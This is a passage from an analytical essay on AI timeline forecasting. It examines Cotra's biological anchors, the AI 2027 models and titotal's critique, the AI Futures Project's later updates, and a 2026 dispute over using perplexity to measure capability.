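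The modellers have also proposed ways to narrow the ranges. Ho and Whitfill argue that existing claims rest on weak data and misspecified models, and that targeted experiments would help most. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give its research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Random assignment would change one input without changing the other, so it would serve the same purpose as the storm in the fish market. They admit this would be expensive, and suggest using AI labour instead of human labour, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

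One reader of Ho and Whitfill's proposal questioned the whole approach and suggested studying the tasks that AI would have to take over, such as learning from few examples or continuing to learn on the job. That might reveal obstacles that a single exponent hides. It would not replace the experiments, because a laboratory whose AI could do every research task might still be limited by its computing power.

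## The biological anchors model and how its parameters fared

A takeoff model needs a starting date from a timeline model. The landmark timeline model of the early 2020s was Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), from Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when a developer could afford the computing power to train a "transformative" AI model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median was about 2050. Enough time has passed to compare several of her inputs with what happened.

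### From the brain to a date

Cotra started her estimate from the human brain, measuring computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a computer. Joseph Carlsmith, who consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP a second is enough to match the brain. Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones.

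Running a model is much cheaper than training it. For most of her estimates she used

training FLOP = F × H × N.

F is the number of FLOP the model performs while taking in as much as a person does in one second. N is the number of examples it learns from, which rises with the number of the network's adjustable parameters. H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how many seconds of experience each example must contain. Cotra did not know H, so her anchors consist of three ranges for it and three estimates taken more directly from biology.

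| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Examples lasting seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | One parameter per byte of the human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Examples lasting hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Examples lasting about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
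| Evolution | All animal brain activity since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that even the evolution anchor is too low, and assumed that in that case transformative AI would not arrive this century.

For the medium horizon, F is 10^16 and H is about 32,000 seconds, or nearly nine hours. For a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses, the scaling rule in one of Cotra's examples gives an N of about 6.5 × 10^14. Multiplying F, H and N gives 2 × 10^35. Cotra used a range of values for each term and got a median of 3 × 10^34.

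Three trends then bring the computation needed for training within a developer's budget. In Epoch AI's summary, better algorithms halve the FLOP required every two to three years, and the price of computing halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen about a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP.

The next table follows the medium-horizon median. It assumes that better algorithms halve the compute requirement every 2.5 years, that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, that the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2025, and that the American economy grows by 3 per cent a year from $21 trillion in 2020.

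| Year | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Largest training run | FLOP affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7.5 × 10^33 | 4 × 10^17 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^26 |
| 2035 | 4.7 × 10^32 | 6.4 × 10^18 | $32 billion | 2 × 10^29 |
| 2045 | 2.9 × 10^31 | 1.0 × 10^20 | $440 billion | 4.5 × 10^31 |

Training becomes affordable on this path in 2044. Since that is the median year for the medium-horizon anchor, the anchor has by then contributed half of its 30 per cent weight, or 15 percentage points, to the overall probability. Adding the contributions of all six anchors gives the overall probability by each year. Epoch AI reports about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100.

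### The measurement test, anchor by anchor

Spending and hardware prices easily pass the measurement test because companies record both in dollars. Algorithmic efficiency can also be measured, by the FLOP needed to reach a fixed standard, but the result depends on which standard a researcher picks.

The lifetime anchor multiplies 10^9 seconds of growing up by 10^15 FLOP a second to get 10^24 FLOP. Nobody can measure a brain's FLOP directly, but Cotra's adjustments to the total are a larger problem. She raised it about a thousandfold to allow for inefficient human designs, a choice she called somewhat arbitrary. She then raised it again, reasoning that otherwise some company would probably have trained a transformative model already.

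The genome anchor uses the firmest biological number in the report, the genome's 750 million bytes. Its weak point is converting bytes of DNA into network parameters. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a compact network. She found the anchor more plausible as a guess at how much of a model's training has to involve long tasks.

To estimate the computation done by evolution, Cotra multiplied 10^16 seconds by 10^21 animals alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm, or 10^4 FLOP a second. The essay *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that computation inside individual worms has no bearing on how humans evolved. Cotra counted worms because she thought the average human ancestor was also tiny. Even so, a new count of nematodes would probably not change anyone's view of how much computation it takes to train an AI.

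The horizon length is the most troublesome input because so much depends on it. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes Cotra's definition of it as how much data a model must process before it is clear whether a small change to the model improves or worsens performance. This is a real definition with a unit, subjective seconds, but the model in question does not exist yet, and existing systems are a poor guide. OpenAI's bot for the video game Dota learned to play 20-minute games well with a horizon of only about two minutes, largely because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy.

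Cotra also showed that when a model has to learn skills of different lengths, the effective horizon is sensitive to how the training data is divided among them. Suppose a fraction q of the data can go to the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on up to skills lasting 32 years. The effective horizon is then 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Cotra was right to call the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. With the other assumptions in the worked path unchanged, the short-horizon median becomes affordable in 2034 and the long-horizon median in 2058.

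David Schneider-Joseph found another gap, which Astral Codex Ten publicised in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had compared dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves to judge how far human designs fall short of nature's. These comparisons would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, but her requirement is supposed to describe the algorithms of 2020, and it starts falling from that date. If the estimate described the algorithms of 2000 instead, 20 years of progress at her assumed rate would already have cut it 256-fold by 2020, and the worked path would end in 2037.

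### Yudkowsky's objection and the defence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, thought the whole method was unsound. In his view, the brain and AI reach their abilities by different routes, so the amount of computation the brain uses is almost no guide to how much AI will need. He also expected somebody to find a new way of building AI before 2050. A steady rate of "algorithmic progress" would not capture that, just as a steady trend does not capture the change from 1900, when nobody could build an aeroplane, to 1920, when people could.

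Yudkowsky did offer an anchor of his own, with some embarrassment. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, he placed the computation needed for training somewhere between that of evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and that of a human childhood, in which an intelligent mind learns all it can from experience. On Cotra's raw figures, that range spans 17 orders of magnitude.

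Other critics focused on the mixture of anchors. In *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a 2020 review of a draft, David Roodman objected mainly to the draft's "ecumenical" approach. The *Half-Defence* essay explains why averaging may not help. A chain of five rough guesses, each wrong by a factor of two, will typically be wrong by less than a factor of five, because some of the errors cancel. That works only if every guess has some connection to the truth. Averaging estimates that have no such connection only makes the result look moderate.

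Defenders replied that the anchors do not have to describe how people will actually build AI. They argued that training one enormous network is a brute-force method, and that better ideas could only make AI arrive before the date when such training becomes affordable. Epoch AI calls that date a "soft upper bound". Holden Karnofsky, who had explained the method in *Forecasting transformative AI*, also defended it as a way to bound timelines rather than pinpoint them.

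This is a fair answer to Yudkowsky, but it changes what the number means. If 2050 is a bound rather than a median, an arrival in 2030 would be no surprise, yet the model gave 2030 a probability of only 8 per cent. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra recalled that the model's results, 15 per cent by 2036 and a median of about 2050, were close to her overall view at the time, so she had been using it as a forecast. If the figure is presented as a forecast but defended as a bound, the model is what Pfleiderer calls a chameleon.

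### The parameter that failed

Alexander revisited the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026). By then, most forecasts had moved to between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He relied on John Crox's comparison of newer Epoch AI data with Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, which had extended Cotra's framework. Spending and hardware prices had been close to the forecast, but algorithmic efficiency had grown by about 200 per cent a year, while Cotra had expected 30 per cent.

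Effective compute, the product of physical computing and algorithmic efficiency, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the forecast 3.6-fold. A millionfold increase takes about six years at the faster rate and about eleven at the slower one. Algorithms account for roughly three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest seems to come from longer training runs, which the forecasters had ignored.

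Alexander traces the error to how Cotra used her main source, a paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and found that the FLOP needed to match the oldest had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68 per cent a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate, reasoning that researchers improve faster on a narrow benchmark than they would on a transformative task that nobody can practise on. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 classifier had become easy.

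He concludes that correcting this single parameter would have brought the forecast very close to current ones. The worked path shows that this depends on Cotra's ceiling on how far algorithms could improve by 2100, which he does not discuss. Cotra set the ceiling at about a hundredfold for the short-horizon anchor and a thousandfold for the genome anchor. The table gives the year in which the medium-horizon median becomes affordable, with and without a thousandfold ceiling.

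| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | No ceiling | Thousandfold ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 32% (the worked path) | 2044 | 2044 |
| 68% (Hernandez and Brown) | 2038 | 2043 |
| 200% (newer data) | 2032 | 2043 |

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress brings the forecast date forward by twelve years if that progress has no ceiling, but makes almost no difference if it does, because algorithms then reach their limit in 2026 and only cheaper chips and bigger budgets can close the rest of the gap. If the newer figures are right, the ceiling was at least as important a mistake as the rate.

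Crox's recalculation also supports Alexander less directly than it seems to. It moved Davidson's forecast for the full automation of the economy from 2040 to about 2030, but the measured trends in computing and algorithms account only for the shift to late 2034. The rest came from a judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 per cent of AI research tasks, which cut the effective compute required for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

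Alexander thinks the choice of anchors mattered little, since the high and low ones cancel out and the middle one alone gives nearly the same answer. That is true of the average, but a forecaster who had chosen only the short or long horizon would have been ten or more years away from it. He also argues that AI has ruled out the shortest horizon, because METR finds it can complete tasks that take people hours. But this confuses two meanings of "horizon". METR measures the length of task a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon describes the experience a model needs in training. If a model trained mostly to predict the next word can do hours of work, that is evidence *for* the short-horizon anchor.

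People also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new paradigm arrived. Alexander thinks it didn't, but he considers Yudkowsky's argument sound that AI would come before 2050 either because deep learning would succeed early or because something would replace it. The *Half-Defence* essay counts "test-time compute", letting a model reason for longer before it answers, as the kind of shift Yudkowsky meant. It notes that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before.

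### Why the error was findable

By the standard of the reservoir example, Cotra was wrong but not mathy. She wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and that many readers would want to change her numbers, and critics did question them. The blogger Nostalgebraist mainly argued that the model was a wrapper for Moore's law (the steady fall in the cost of computing), but also remarked in passing that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also complained that the model was overconfident because she had entered key rates as single values instead of ranges. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median forecast to 2040.

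She also shows her arithmetic, so readers can check it. In one example, she calculates the compute needed to train a model to master new video games. The printed formula gives about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, but her stated answer is 2 × 10^25, which matches the smaller network she describes in the text. The error is harmless, and readers can find it with a calculator.

The rate of algorithmic progress, the parameter that failed, is still hard to estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of between about three- and fourfold a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts recent progress at 16- to 60-fold when it includes improvements made after the main training run. Researchers at least have data to disagree about here, which they don't have for the computation done by worms.

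The arrival date alone could not have exposed the mistake. At least one forecaster put his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median near 2030, which led a critic to ask whether the method or the intuition had produced the result. On the worked path, a short horizon with her original rate of algorithmic progress gives 2034, and a medium horizon with the newer rate and no ceiling gives 2032. Transformative AI in the early 2030s would fit either set of inputs. People could identify the wrong input years before any such arrival only because algorithmic efficiency was named, had a unit, and could be measured whether or not the forecast came true.

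## The AI 2027 timeline model and its critics

Cotra had to guess how much computation a transformative AI would need, but by 2025 forecasters could start from a trend in the length of the tasks that AI systems were already completing. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which a company automates its coding in early 2027 and has a superintelligence by the end of that year. Nearly a million people visited the website within weeks. One of the story's research supplements, mainly by Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, contains two models of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply.

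In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, examined the models and their code in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that everyone agreed the critique was high quality. In December, the forecasters replied at length in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

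### The two models

The simpler model extends the trend in time horizons. METR had found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and faster after that. Lifland and Jurkovic started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 per cent success and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. Jurkovic set the horizon for a superhuman coder at a month and a half of work, and Lifland set it at ten years. The model calculates how long the trend takes to reach that horizon and adds a few months for making the system cheap and fast. It then shortens the total, on the assumption that AI will speed up AI research. A computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from ranges the forecasters chose.

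The forecasters preferred their second model, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts with the date when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering problems. It then extends the time horizon until AI can reliably complete month-long projects with clear instructions and tests. Finally, it adds several gaps, which are guesses at how long further improvements would take, such as handling larger and more complex software. Using the forecasters' central values, titotal counted about 18 months for the time-horizon step and 24.5 months for the remaining steps.

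With Lifland's values, the first model had a median of August 2027 and the second December 2028. His own median was 2030 because he expected the factors he had left out to cause delays. Kokotajlo's was 2028, so the story's date was earlier than both men's medians. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the date had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that the whole team still saw it as one of the most likely years at publication. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the website saying so.

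### Ten times the first doubling

The forecasters gave 45 per cent probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. They gave 10 per cent to doublings that slow down and the rest to steady ones. On the accelerating curve, if the first doubling takes T months, the next takes 0.9T and the one after that 0.81T. The first n doublings together take

10T × (1 − 0.9^n) months.

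As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks to zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 10T. If T is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around January 2029, whatever its starting value. The table shows how many months the two curves take to reach each forecaster's threshold, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours and ignoring any effect of AI on research.

| Starting horizon | Threshold | Steady doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
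|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 | 29 |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 | 37 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 | just under 45 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 | just under 45 |

Starting the horizon 60 billion times lower adds more than 13 years to the steady curve and between 8 and 15 months to the accelerating one. A Reddit user had tried the lower start in the group's own code, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median was 2035. The accelerating curve is just as strange at the top, where the central values have the horizon growing from a thousand years of work to ten thousand in about five weeks. When titotal entered a date in 2030, the formula returned a complex number. As titotal acknowledged, these results don't prove the curve wrong over a short period, because the simulation stops using it at the threshold.

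AI Futures Project answered that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easy it is to double the horizon depends on how capable the AI already is. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example. If we run the 10 per cent rule backwards from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling takes about 16 years and the horizon becomes infinite after about 163 years.

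But the answer depends heavily on two numbers, the current doubling time and the 10 per cent. If each doubling were 5 per cent shorter than the last, the horizon would become infinite in 90 months, and at 15 per cent it would do so in 30. The forecasters had given the doubling time a range of 2.5 to 9 months but entered the 10 per cent as a single value, without explaining why they chose it. titotal called this "crazy". By then Lifland had prepared an update that gave the figure a range and also allowed the acceleration to begin later, at a longer horizon. titotal found the later start no easier to justify.

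### Why the curve should bend upwards

One of the reasons the write-up gave for acceleration was that companies had begun to release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that this implies the opposite. If an early model was released seven months after training and a recent one after only one month, the gap between their training dates was six months longer than the gap between their release dates, so progress was slower than it looked. The forecasters agreed and dropped the argument.

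Another reason was that horizons had recently been doubling about twice as fast as before. METR had warned that this might be a one-time gain from training AI to work as agents, and the forecasters now accept that it is not strong evidence. The forecasters had also suggested that going from week-long to year-long tasks might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week, since it needs fewer new skills. That fits the 10 per cent rule, because each step is about six doublings and 0.9^6 is 0.53. But titotal doubted that it needs fewer new skills, because an amateur can often finish a week's job by following tutorials, whereas a year's job takes somebody with years of experience. There are also fewer examples of year-long work for an AI to learn from.

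In their reply, the forecasters relied mainly on an argument they had earlier treated as uncertain. METR measures a task's length by how long people need to do it, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. If a finite amount of progress will produce such an AI, the horizon has to grow from minutes to infinity along the way, which it cannot do by doubling at a steady rate.

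The logic is sound if one accepts that premise, but it doesn't determine the shape of the curve. The horizon could double steadily until AI handles year-long projects and only then rise sharply. The forecasters called this conceivable but thought a sudden change unlikely. Lifland also tested the 10 per cent figure by estimating how difficult various steps are and then calculating what his estimates implied. Between hours and weeks, each doubling came out about 7 per cent easier than the last, and between weeks and years about 30 per cent easier. By his own judgement, then, the 10 per cent curve rises too fast at first and too slowly later. With 7 per cent, the horizon would reach Jurkovic's threshold in 33 months instead of 29.

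METR's data cannot determine which curve to use. titotal fitted two accelerating three-parameter curves to the eleven data points and saw almost no difference in how well they fit. The time horizon becomes infinite before 2030 on one curve but is only a few months by then on the other. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend, without endorsing any of them.

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
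|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The forecasters' accelerating curve, with AI speeding up research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady doublings at the 2024–25 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentler acceleration, fitted to all the data | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady doublings at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at ten hours | never | never |

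The forecasters replied that this part of the critique "would have been very at home on our own blog". Both sides therefore agree that the model fails the identification test for any precise date. titotal concluded that with so few data points it is better to stay with METR's steady doublings, but the forecasters now think they should have given the accelerating curve more than the 45 per cent they gave it, because of the argument about infinite horizons.

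### Where the text and the code parted

titotal also ran the first model backwards in time, which the forecasters had not done. The model multiplies the pace of research by a factor that rises as AI improves, from about 1.1 in 2025 to 8.5 (Lifland's value) when the superhuman coder arrives. Running it back to 2022 gave a factor of about 0.6, as if AI tools had been slowing researchers down. It also implied that progress had sped up by about two thirds since then, although Jurkovic had estimated in the same write-up that AI tools were adding between 3 and 30 per cent.

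The cause was a coding error. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code set the factor at the geometric mean of its starting and ending values, √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the amounts above 1 and then add 1 back, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.87. Correcting the error made the median nine months later. It also made the accelerating curve fit past horizons much better, which the forecasters attributed largely to luck.

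By Romer's standard this was a mistake like Lucas's faulty proof, not mathiness, but it was harder to find. titotal complained that the write-up contained almost no equations, and the forecasters admitted it was too imprecise to show which calculation Lifland had intended. The papers Romer criticized printed their algebra next to their prose, whereas a reader checking this write-up had to work out the mathematics from about 300 lines of code.

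In the write-up of the second model, the forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, with an assumed ceiling of 2.0, to estimate when AI would reach 1.5, roughly the best human score. The estimate depends heavily on the ceiling, since a curve with a ceiling of 1.4 would never reach 1.5. The forecasters defended 2.0 as a reasonable judgement, based on METR's estimates and the scores people had already achieved. But titotal found that the simulation did not use the fitted curve, and instead used dates the forecasters had typed in themselves.

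| Source of the date | 80% range for matching the best humans on RE-Bench |
|---|---|
| Fitted curve | early 2026 to early 2027 |
| Lifland | September 2025 to January 2031 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 |

titotal at first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word and apologised on learning that the write-up did list the forecasters' dates. The forecasters said the curve had informed their dates without determining them, and that readers could tell as much because the two of them gave different ones. They still added a sentence to make this clear. They also agreed that the RE-Bench step had little point, and blamed its survival partly on lack of time.

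A smaller complaint concerned the word "exponential". The forecasters used it for the curve with steady doublings, but once AI speeds up research, that curve also grows faster than exponentially. Readers told that the model gave substantial weight to exponential growth would have pictured a slower curve than the one it simulated. The forecasters added a qualification.

### The graph

The website also showed a graph of past AI systems, with a curve that rose steeply to reach a superhuman coder in early 2027. Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo shared versions of it as new systems came out. Kokotajlo warned that it was "way too early to call", while Alexander wrote that OpenAI's newest models had landed on "the faster curve we predicted".

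Neither model had produced that curve. According to its caption, each doubling of the horizon gets 15 per cent easier, but the models used 10 per cent. The graph also showed one system at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two earliest systems, though including them would have made the fit look worse. Lifland told titotal that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. Months later the forecasters found that the curve did not match its caption either, because another bug had made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15 per cent easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon.

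AI Futures Project apologised for the bug and agreed that it should have plotted an actual run of the model or labelled the curve clearly. But it thought titotal had exaggerated the mistake's importance. The graph was meant to show how the story unfolds, and its caption did not attribute it to the model. The curve was also higher in 2025 than a typical run that reaches the superhuman coder in March 2027. A new system that landed on the curve was therefore ahead of that run, so comparing new systems with the curve had understated the case for early dates.

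The second point is correct, but readers had no way of knowing it. The text beside the graph began "In our timelines forecast, we predict", and most people would have taken the curve for the forecast. This is the clearest failure of the inference test in *AI 2027* and the part closest to mathiness in Romer's sense, because a claim about what "we predicted" should come from a model that made the prediction.

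### How the forecasters handled correction

The group had offered bounties for criticism and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Correcting all the problems the two found, along with a few smaller ones, moved the first model's median with Lifland's values from August 2027 to November 2029. Counted from April 2025, the predicted wait nearly doubled. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. The group published these figures itself, marked its larger edits to the write-up, and added a warning that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

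Romer reported that Lucas and Moll, by contrast, heard about the problem with "observationally equivalent" before publication and left the phrase unchanged. A website is easier to edit than a journal article, but Lucas and Moll only had to add a word or two. The forecasters do much better on the correction test, though they rejected the word "bad", described errors of this size as normal in a young field, and denied misrepresenting the code. They also defended publishing a model that rests on so much judgement.

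After the corrections, the model still gave a 30 per cent chance of a superhuman coder in 2027, which is high enough to support the forecasters' central claim that this was a serious possibility. But that figure depends heavily on how much weight the forecasters give to an accelerating curve that the data neither support nor rule out.

### Canducci's "mathiness"

In July 2025 Massimo Canducci wrote in Future Scouting's *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* that the scenario's graphs, equations and appendices gave an unearned impression of rigour. He described this as "what cognitive scientists call 'mathiness'", although the word came from Romer, an economist. Canducci defined it as the use of mathematical formalism to lend credibility to speculative claims.

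This is closer to the padding Lipton and Steinhardt complained about than to what Romer meant, and it would apply even to a model whose author had openly labelled every guess. The critic was right that the forecasters set the 10 per cent arbitrarily and gave it no range. But that is a failure of identification, and the write-up stated the 10 per cent plainly. He did not mention that the published curve came from neither model, which would have been much better evidence for his charge.

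Canducci's definition would also cover a calculation that he quoted with approval. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI forecasts, had given each of eight conditions for the scenario a 5 per cent chance and multiplied them to get 0.0000000039 per cent. The multiplication is correct if the conditions are independent, but in the story they are closely linked, because faster AI research makes most of the later events more likely. If every condition after the first had a 50 per cent chance once the earlier ones were met, the probability would be about 0.04 per cent, ten million times higher. That would still be small, as the probability of any detailed story about the future would be.

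### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) announced the group's new model on 31 December. The model covers progress from the automation of coding to superintelligence. Its first milestone is now the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is slightly less demanding than the superhuman coder.

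Several of the changes respond directly to titotal's criticisms. The simulation now starts in 2012, so anyone can compare its output with what actually happened, and a web page lets users change the parameters and see how the results change. The model no longer includes the RE-Bench step. It replaces the separate guesses about gaps with a single optional gap, and it allows for software research getting harder as it advances.

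The new model keeps the accelerating curve. By default, each doubling takes 8 per cent less effective compute than the last, so infinitely many doublings would take only 12.5 times as much as the first. Thomas Kwa found in a research note for METR that changing this one setting could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. titotal had also objected to fitting so many parameters to so few data points, and that objection applies even more to the new model, which has 33 parameters. The forecasters reply that they would otherwise have to account for the same factors by intuition, which nobody could inspect.

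In August 2026 the group largely accepted the objection to its main input. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about the acceleration. They added a method based on AI companies' revenue and another, which they prefer, based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

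A simple version of the uplift method assumes that the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028. Raising the final uplift from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, whereas moving from Jurkovic's threshold to Lifland's added 28 months on the steady time-horizon curve.

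The result depends more on the current uplift, which is disputed. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. With the other values unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident as a result. But he had guessed the main values for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing values.

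The forecasters' dates have moved in both directions. When the model came out, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. In April 2026 he moved it to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The original story also made predictions specific enough to check against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the story's pace. By August they put it at 70 to 90 per cent.

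The largest revision came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given this only a 50 per cent chance before 2029.

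A single estimate for one company prompted this change, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale, its contribution could range from about 1.2 to 2.4 times. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. Lifland and colleagues state this condition in the text but not in the post's subtitle, where they write that the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen "in 2027 After All". Since people are more likely to repeat the subtitle than the condition, the update only partly passes the dependence test.

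## What the variables of AI forecasting models refer to

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project used an estimate of how much AI had sped up research at one company to calculate a date for superhuman research. To judge whether such a calculation is valid, we first need to know what its inputs stand for. Recent models share five inputs: time horizon, effective compute, the speed-up of AI research, research taste, and an end point such as the superhuman coder. People can measure some of these far better than others. A dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 showed that even an exact measurement can fail to capture what a word means.

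### Perplexity as a yardstick for capability

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argued that AI companies should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each step, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gave the actual next token a probability of p, the loss at that step is −ln p. Log-perplexity is the average of these losses. It is 0.69 if the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/2, and 0.29 if the probability is 3/4.

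Log-perplexity easily passes the measurement test, because anyone with the model and the text can calculate it. OpenAI used its own source code as the text, and KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain of METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The lines show log-perplexity falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The faster rate raises the typical probability of a correct token by about 17 per cent a year.

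Comparing models from different companies is harder, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose one model treats a phrase as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, while another splits it into two tokens and gives each 1/2. Both models assign the whole phrase a probability of 1/4, but the loss per token is 1.39 for the first and 0.69 for the second. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that OpenAI's own curve does not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Companies could solve this by measuring loss per character on the same text.

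In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, raised the more basic objection that this loss describes a model after its first stage of training, on text. It takes no account of the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, gives the scores of several OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so it predicts text better, yet it scores 137 against o3's 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

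Kaplan also worried that a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. He thought a limit on the first stage would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. He still called loss an excellent research tool, and he published Anthropic's own figures.

OpenAI's numbers describe prediction accurately, but people who ask how capable an AI is usually want to know what it can do after all its training. Kaplan's preferred index comes closer to measuring that but is much less exact. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, on which every degree is the same increase in temperature. On his view, the scores can rank o3 above GPT-4.5, but a 12-point lead has no fixed meaning.

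### Time horizon

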